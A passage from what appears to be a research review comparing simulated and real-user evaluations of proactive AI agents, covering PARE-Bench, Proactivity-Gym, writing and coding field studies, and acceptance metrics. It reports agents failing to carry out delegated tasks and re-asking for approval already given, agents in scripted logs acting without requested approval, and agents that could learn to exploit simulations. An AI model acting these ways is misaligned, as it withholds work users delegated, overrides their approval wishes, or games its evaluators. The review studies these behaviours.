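| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 14.2% | 17.6% |

Claude completed as many tasks as Gemini 3 Flash with a third fewer proposals. But it wasn't reliable, completing 61% of the tasks in at least one of four runs and only 18% in all four. Gemma proposed almost as rarely as Claude, but the user ignored 75% of its proposals and looked for more information. Nathani and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposals came too early. Most of them never got an answer, because the 10 turns ran out.

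To see how much depends on the simulated user, Nathani and colleagues repeated 50 of the scenarios with two other models in that role.

| | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's proposals accepted | 79.8% | 49.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash's proposals accepted | 68.0% | 32.9% | 74.6% |
| Tasks Claude completed | 45.5% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| Tasks Gemini 3 Flash completed | 35.0% | 26.0% | 44.5% |

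The same agent can have an acceptance rate of 50% or 80%, depending on which model plays the user. The agents' ranking by acceptance stays roughly the same, but their ranking by completed tasks changes, contrary to Nathani and colleagues' conclusion that the order does not change. On completed tasks, Gemini 3 Flash goes from well behind Claude to well ahead of it. Part of that swing may be a labelling error, since the results reported for Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5-mini as the user look more like Gemini 3 Pro's on the full benchmark. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude tied on the full benchmark, so Gemini 3 Flash's eight-point lead with Qwen as the user is still a change. Replacing the simulated user with a person might therefore change the ranking too.

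Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may not capture people's fatigue, moods and multitasking, and that they don't model differences in how much people trust an agent.

### Simulating a week

Ten turns are also too few for an agent's behaviour to change how its user treats it. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) presents a longer simulation, Proactivity-Gym, with 124 tasks across 10 handwritten scenarios that each cover 7 to 10 simulated days. Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they let the agent do without approval.

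In one scenario, a user named Jordan asks on Monday whether a monitor really costs £150. The agent should work out that Jordan also needs a £10 cable. On Tuesday Jordan has 20 minutes free, which isn't enough for both a purchase that must happen by noon and a warranty discussion that can wait. On Sunday the price falls to £135. If Jordan bought the monitor on Tuesday, the agent should prepare a claim for the £15 difference. Otherwise, it should mention the new price. A replay could include only one version of Sunday's task, because the task depends on what the agent did on Tuesday.

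Fixed rules determine whether the simulated user approves, refuses or postpones a request, and a language model only writes the reply. This keeps the user consistent, but it also means an agent can't talk the user into something, as it might with a real person.

Oh and colleagues score four things:

- task capability, from 0 to 100, for finding needs and doing the work well;
- temporal allocation, the share of runs in which the agent deals with the more urgent of two competing tasks and explicitly postpones the other;
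- depth agreement, the share of tasks in which the agent goes as far as the user wants, whether that means preparing something, suggesting it or carrying it out;
- judged trust, from 1 to 5, which two language models assign after reading the interaction so far.

They tested nine models in up to three agent frameworks each, for 23 combinations and 2,070 runs covering at least 39 years of simulated life, which no study with people could match. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 65.1 for task capability, 51.7% for temporal allocation and 52.4% for depth agreement. Every other model averaged below 20% for temporal allocation. The temporal allocation score understates how well the models set priorities, because an agent that does the urgent task and says nothing about the other gets no credit. Across all combinations, the agents chose the right task to do first 44% of the time but explicitly postponed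 the other only 11% of the time.

The agents also tended to do too little when the user had delegated a task. In 77% of those cases they never made a valid attempt to carry it out. An agent that did this in real use would keep asking for approval its owner had already given.

Language models gave Claude Opus 5 a trust score of 4.25 out of 5, even though it went as far as the user wanted (depth agreement) in only about half of the tasks. Across runs, trust scores had a correlation of 0.70 with task capability and only 0.23 with depth agreement. The scores seem to depend more on how well the agent did the work than on whether it went as far as the user wanted.

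People seem to lose trust in an agent that ignores their wishes about when to ask for approval, even if its work is correct. Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals to read 14 scenarios, including four week-long logs, as if they were the user. In the logs, the work was always correct, but the agent sometimes acted without the approval the user had asked for, or asked again after the user had told it to go ahead. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent broke a preference it had been following, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to following it. In one log with a single lapse in the middle, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants thought the agent's last action was appropriate.

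The lapse mattered most when the agent did too much. When the user had required approval, 68% of choices favoured an agent that asked first but left something out over one that completed the work without asking. When the user had delegated the task, only 15% favoured the incomplete work.

The participants also liked help they could review later. They said they would have accepted correct help that competed with their current task in 27% of cases, and help prepared overnight in 98%, even if they had to correct it in the morning. These answers may overstate how often people would accept such help in practice, because saying you would correct a draft is easier than correcting it before work.

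The study is good evidence that language models are poor judges of trust. It doesn't validate the ranking of the 23 combinations, because the participants read prepared scripts and never used any of those agents.

### What people did with real suggestions

Two field studies recorded how people responded during their own work. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, a study from Google DeepMind and Cornell, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor to use for a week. The participants set up their own AI "partners", such as one that looks for missing evidence, and described when each should step in. A partner first appeared as a small tag beside the text, and the tag faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it. The partners intervened 1,100 times in 66 writing sessions.

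Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied a feature in a JetBrains code editor that suggests improvements to code quality. Fifteen professional developers used it on their own projects for five working days, and it intervened 229 times. The table shows how often the developers opened a suggestion, depending on what they had just done.

| What the person had just done | Interventions | Opened |
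|---|---|---|
| Writers: paused | 660 | 36% |
| Writers: finished a sentence | 295 | 44% |
| Writers: selected some text | 145 | 65% |
| Developers: turned down an AI edit | 39 | 31% |
| Developers: gave the AI a vague instruction | 35 | 46% |
| Developers: committed finished code | 155 | 52% |

People were more receptive after finishing something than in the middle of it. Developers actively dismissed 62% of the suggestions that followed a rejected edit, and one said these felt "like advertisement". Pauses were a poor signal for writers because someone who pauses may be either stuck or concentrating. Selected text was the best signal, but selecting text is close to asking for help with it.

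These rates can't separate good timing from good content, since a suggestion after a commit also differs in content from one after a rejected edit. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) kept the message the same and varied only the timing. In virtual reality, 41 people rode in a self-driving car, sometimes watching the road and sometimes using a phone. Under one policy, a voice announced every event immediately. Under the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on the importance of the event and what the passenger was doing. Each person experienced six situations under both policies.

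Passengers found the second policy more appropriate and felt it interrupted them much less, but their trust didn't differ. The experiment is evidence that people notice better timing, but it doesn't test whether a model can achieve it, because the researchers had fixed every choice in advance. Together with the study by Oh and colleagues, it suggests that people may forgive a badly timed remark more easily than a broken instruction.

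Tang and colleagues tested ProMemAssist, an assistant for people wearing smart glasses, in a similarly short trial. Twelve people each did four tasks with physical objects under different conditions, in about an hour. The researchers recorded the assistant's messages, people's reactions to them and how burdened people felt. Comparing the same people across conditions is fairer than comparing separate groups, but an hour is too short for anyone to get used to an assistant or tired of it.

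### How far the two kinds of evidence agree

Timing affected how users responded in both simulations and studies with people. PARE-Bench's simulated user put off answering proposals about messages it hadn't read yet, and real developers dismissed offers that came while they were still working something out.

Simulated users took up more help than real users did. In PARE-Bench, the usual simulated user accepted between 58% and 78% of the proposals from every model except Gemma. The writers opened 42% of the interventions they received and the developers about 48%, and opening a suggestion is a much smaller step than accepting it. Differences between the tasks explain some of the gap, but real people may also be busy, whereas a simulated user has little to do except pursue the goal that the agent is trying to guess.

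Simulated tests may also exaggerate the harm of some interruptions. The writers rated the system's timeliness at 7.85 out of 10, even though they ignored 641 interventions in about 19 hours of writing, or roughly 34 an hour. This was apparently because a small tag at the edge of the screen is easy to ignore. A simulation that counted the ignored interventions as false alarms would make the system look intolerable. The same number of spoken interruptions would surely have bothered the writers more, but a simulation that counts proposals without modelling how they appear would score both the same.

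Developers use benchmarks mainly to choose between agents, so it matters most whether a simulation ranks agents in the same order as real use. None of these studies can show this, because the two field studies each tested a single system and no agent was tested both in a simulation and with people.

### Why acceptance is a weak measure

An agent can get a high acceptance rate by offering only what people readily accept. Suppose one agent makes 10 offers to add a meeting to the calendar, and its owner accepts all of them, saving a minute each time. Another makes 10 offers to prepare difficult documents, and its owner accepts four, saving half an hour each time. The second agent has a lower acceptance rate, 40% compared with 100%, but it saves two hours rather than 10 minutes.

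People may also accept an offer because it is persuasive or because accepting is easiest. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes a widely used programming tool in which a single keystroke accepts a suggestion. The code counts as accepted even if the programmer then replaces most of it. Tang and colleagues warn that persuasive defaults and users who accept easily can both raise the acceptance rate without making anyone better off. The rate also leaves out every need that the agent missed.

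The rate also depends heavily on the denominator. The writers kept 84% of the text their partners wrote for them, but they had asked for that text after reading a suggestion. The rate was 19% when measured against all 1,100 interventions. Opening a suggestion is also weak evidence of its quality. The developers opened about half of the suggestions they received, but only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable.

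Tolerance could also fade over weeks, as the same kind of tag or message stops being new. The field studies don't show this. The writers' satisfaction rose by about a third of a point per session on a 10-point scale, perhaps because they learned to set up better partners. The developers' rates stayed stable over the five days, but the number of computers actively using the feature fell from 18 to 8. The people who stopped may have had unrelated reasons, but if they were the ones who disliked the suggestions, the rates could have stayed stable even though tolerance fell in the original group.

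Suppose 18 people get the same number of suggestions. Nine keen people open 70% of their suggestions and nine reluctant people open 20%, so the overall rate is 45%. By the end of the week, all the reluctant people and one keen person have stopped using the feature, and the remaining eight open 50%. The overall rate has risen five points, although everyone still using the feature has become less willing to open a suggestion.

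Tang and colleagues recommend reporting acceptance, rejection, ignoring, correction and undoing separately, along with how long people take to resume what they were doing. A tester should also report how many people switched the agent off, and include them in later averages.

### How realistic and how long the studies are

Tang and colleagues grade 13 datasets and studies on three scales. The first is realism. Four of the 13 use constructed cases, four replay complete recordings and three simulate a user. Only ProMemAssist was tested with people in a designed experiment, and only SCALA, an assistant for students, was used in everyday life. The second scale is whether a study compares conditions or policies chosen in advance, which three do. The third is how long a study follows what happens to people. Eleven measure no outcomes for people, and the other two measure only short-term outcomes.

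Keeping the scales separate is useful because a study can be strong on one and weak on another. The field needs long studies, and SCALA ran for a whole semester with 1,508 students. To protect privacy, though, it doesn't link students' identities to their questions, so nobody can tell from its 2,608 sessions whether a particular student came to rely on the assistant, gave up on it or learned more.

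The newer studies don't fill this gap. *When2Talk* compares two policies, but only in a simulator and for about an hour. The writing and programming studies took place during real work, but they lasted about a week and didn't compare people's work with and without the suggestions.

### A trial that would settle it

To find out whether simulation predicts real use, researchers would have to rank the same agents both ways. The study could go like this:

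1. Choose eight agents whose simulated scores differ widely, and freeze their models, software and thresholds for acting.
2. Run them with several different simulated users, and publish each resulting ranking before the trial starts.
3. Randomly assign each participant one agent to use with their own mail and calendar for three months, with the agent switched off in randomly chosen weeks.
4. Compare the weeks with and without the agent on outcomes chosen beforehand, such as missed deadlines, time lost to interruptions and actions the owner hadn't authorised. Include everyone who gave up on the agent.
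5. Rank the agents by how much better off they left people, and compare that ranking with each simulated one.

Testing eight agents is much better than testing four, because two unrelated rankings of four agents match perfectly one time in 24. With eight, a rank correlation above about 0.74 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

If 60% of people are better off with one agent and 45% with another, the trial would need about 170 people per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or nearly 1,400 people for all eight agents. That is far more than the 12 to 41 people in the studies above, but slightly fewer than the number of students in SCALA. Smaller differences would require larger groups, so a trial of this size could confirm the broad order of the agents but not the order of every neighbouring pair.

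If one simulated user ranked the agents in the same order as real users did, developers could use that simulation to choose between agents, even if its acceptance rates were too high. If all the simulations favoured agents that people found too eager, researchers would know what to correct. The trial would still be useful even though the agents would be out of date by the end, because it tests the simulations rather than the agents. Researchers would have to repeat it from time to time, since a simulation that ranks today's agents correctly could fail on agents that have learned to exploit it.

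A cheaper first step would be to have people take the simulated user's place in PARE-Bench and accept or reject a few hundred of the same proposals. Comparing their decisions with the language model's would show where it accepts proposals that people reject, or rejects ones they accept. This comparison wouldn't show how people's tolerance for proposals changes over three months.
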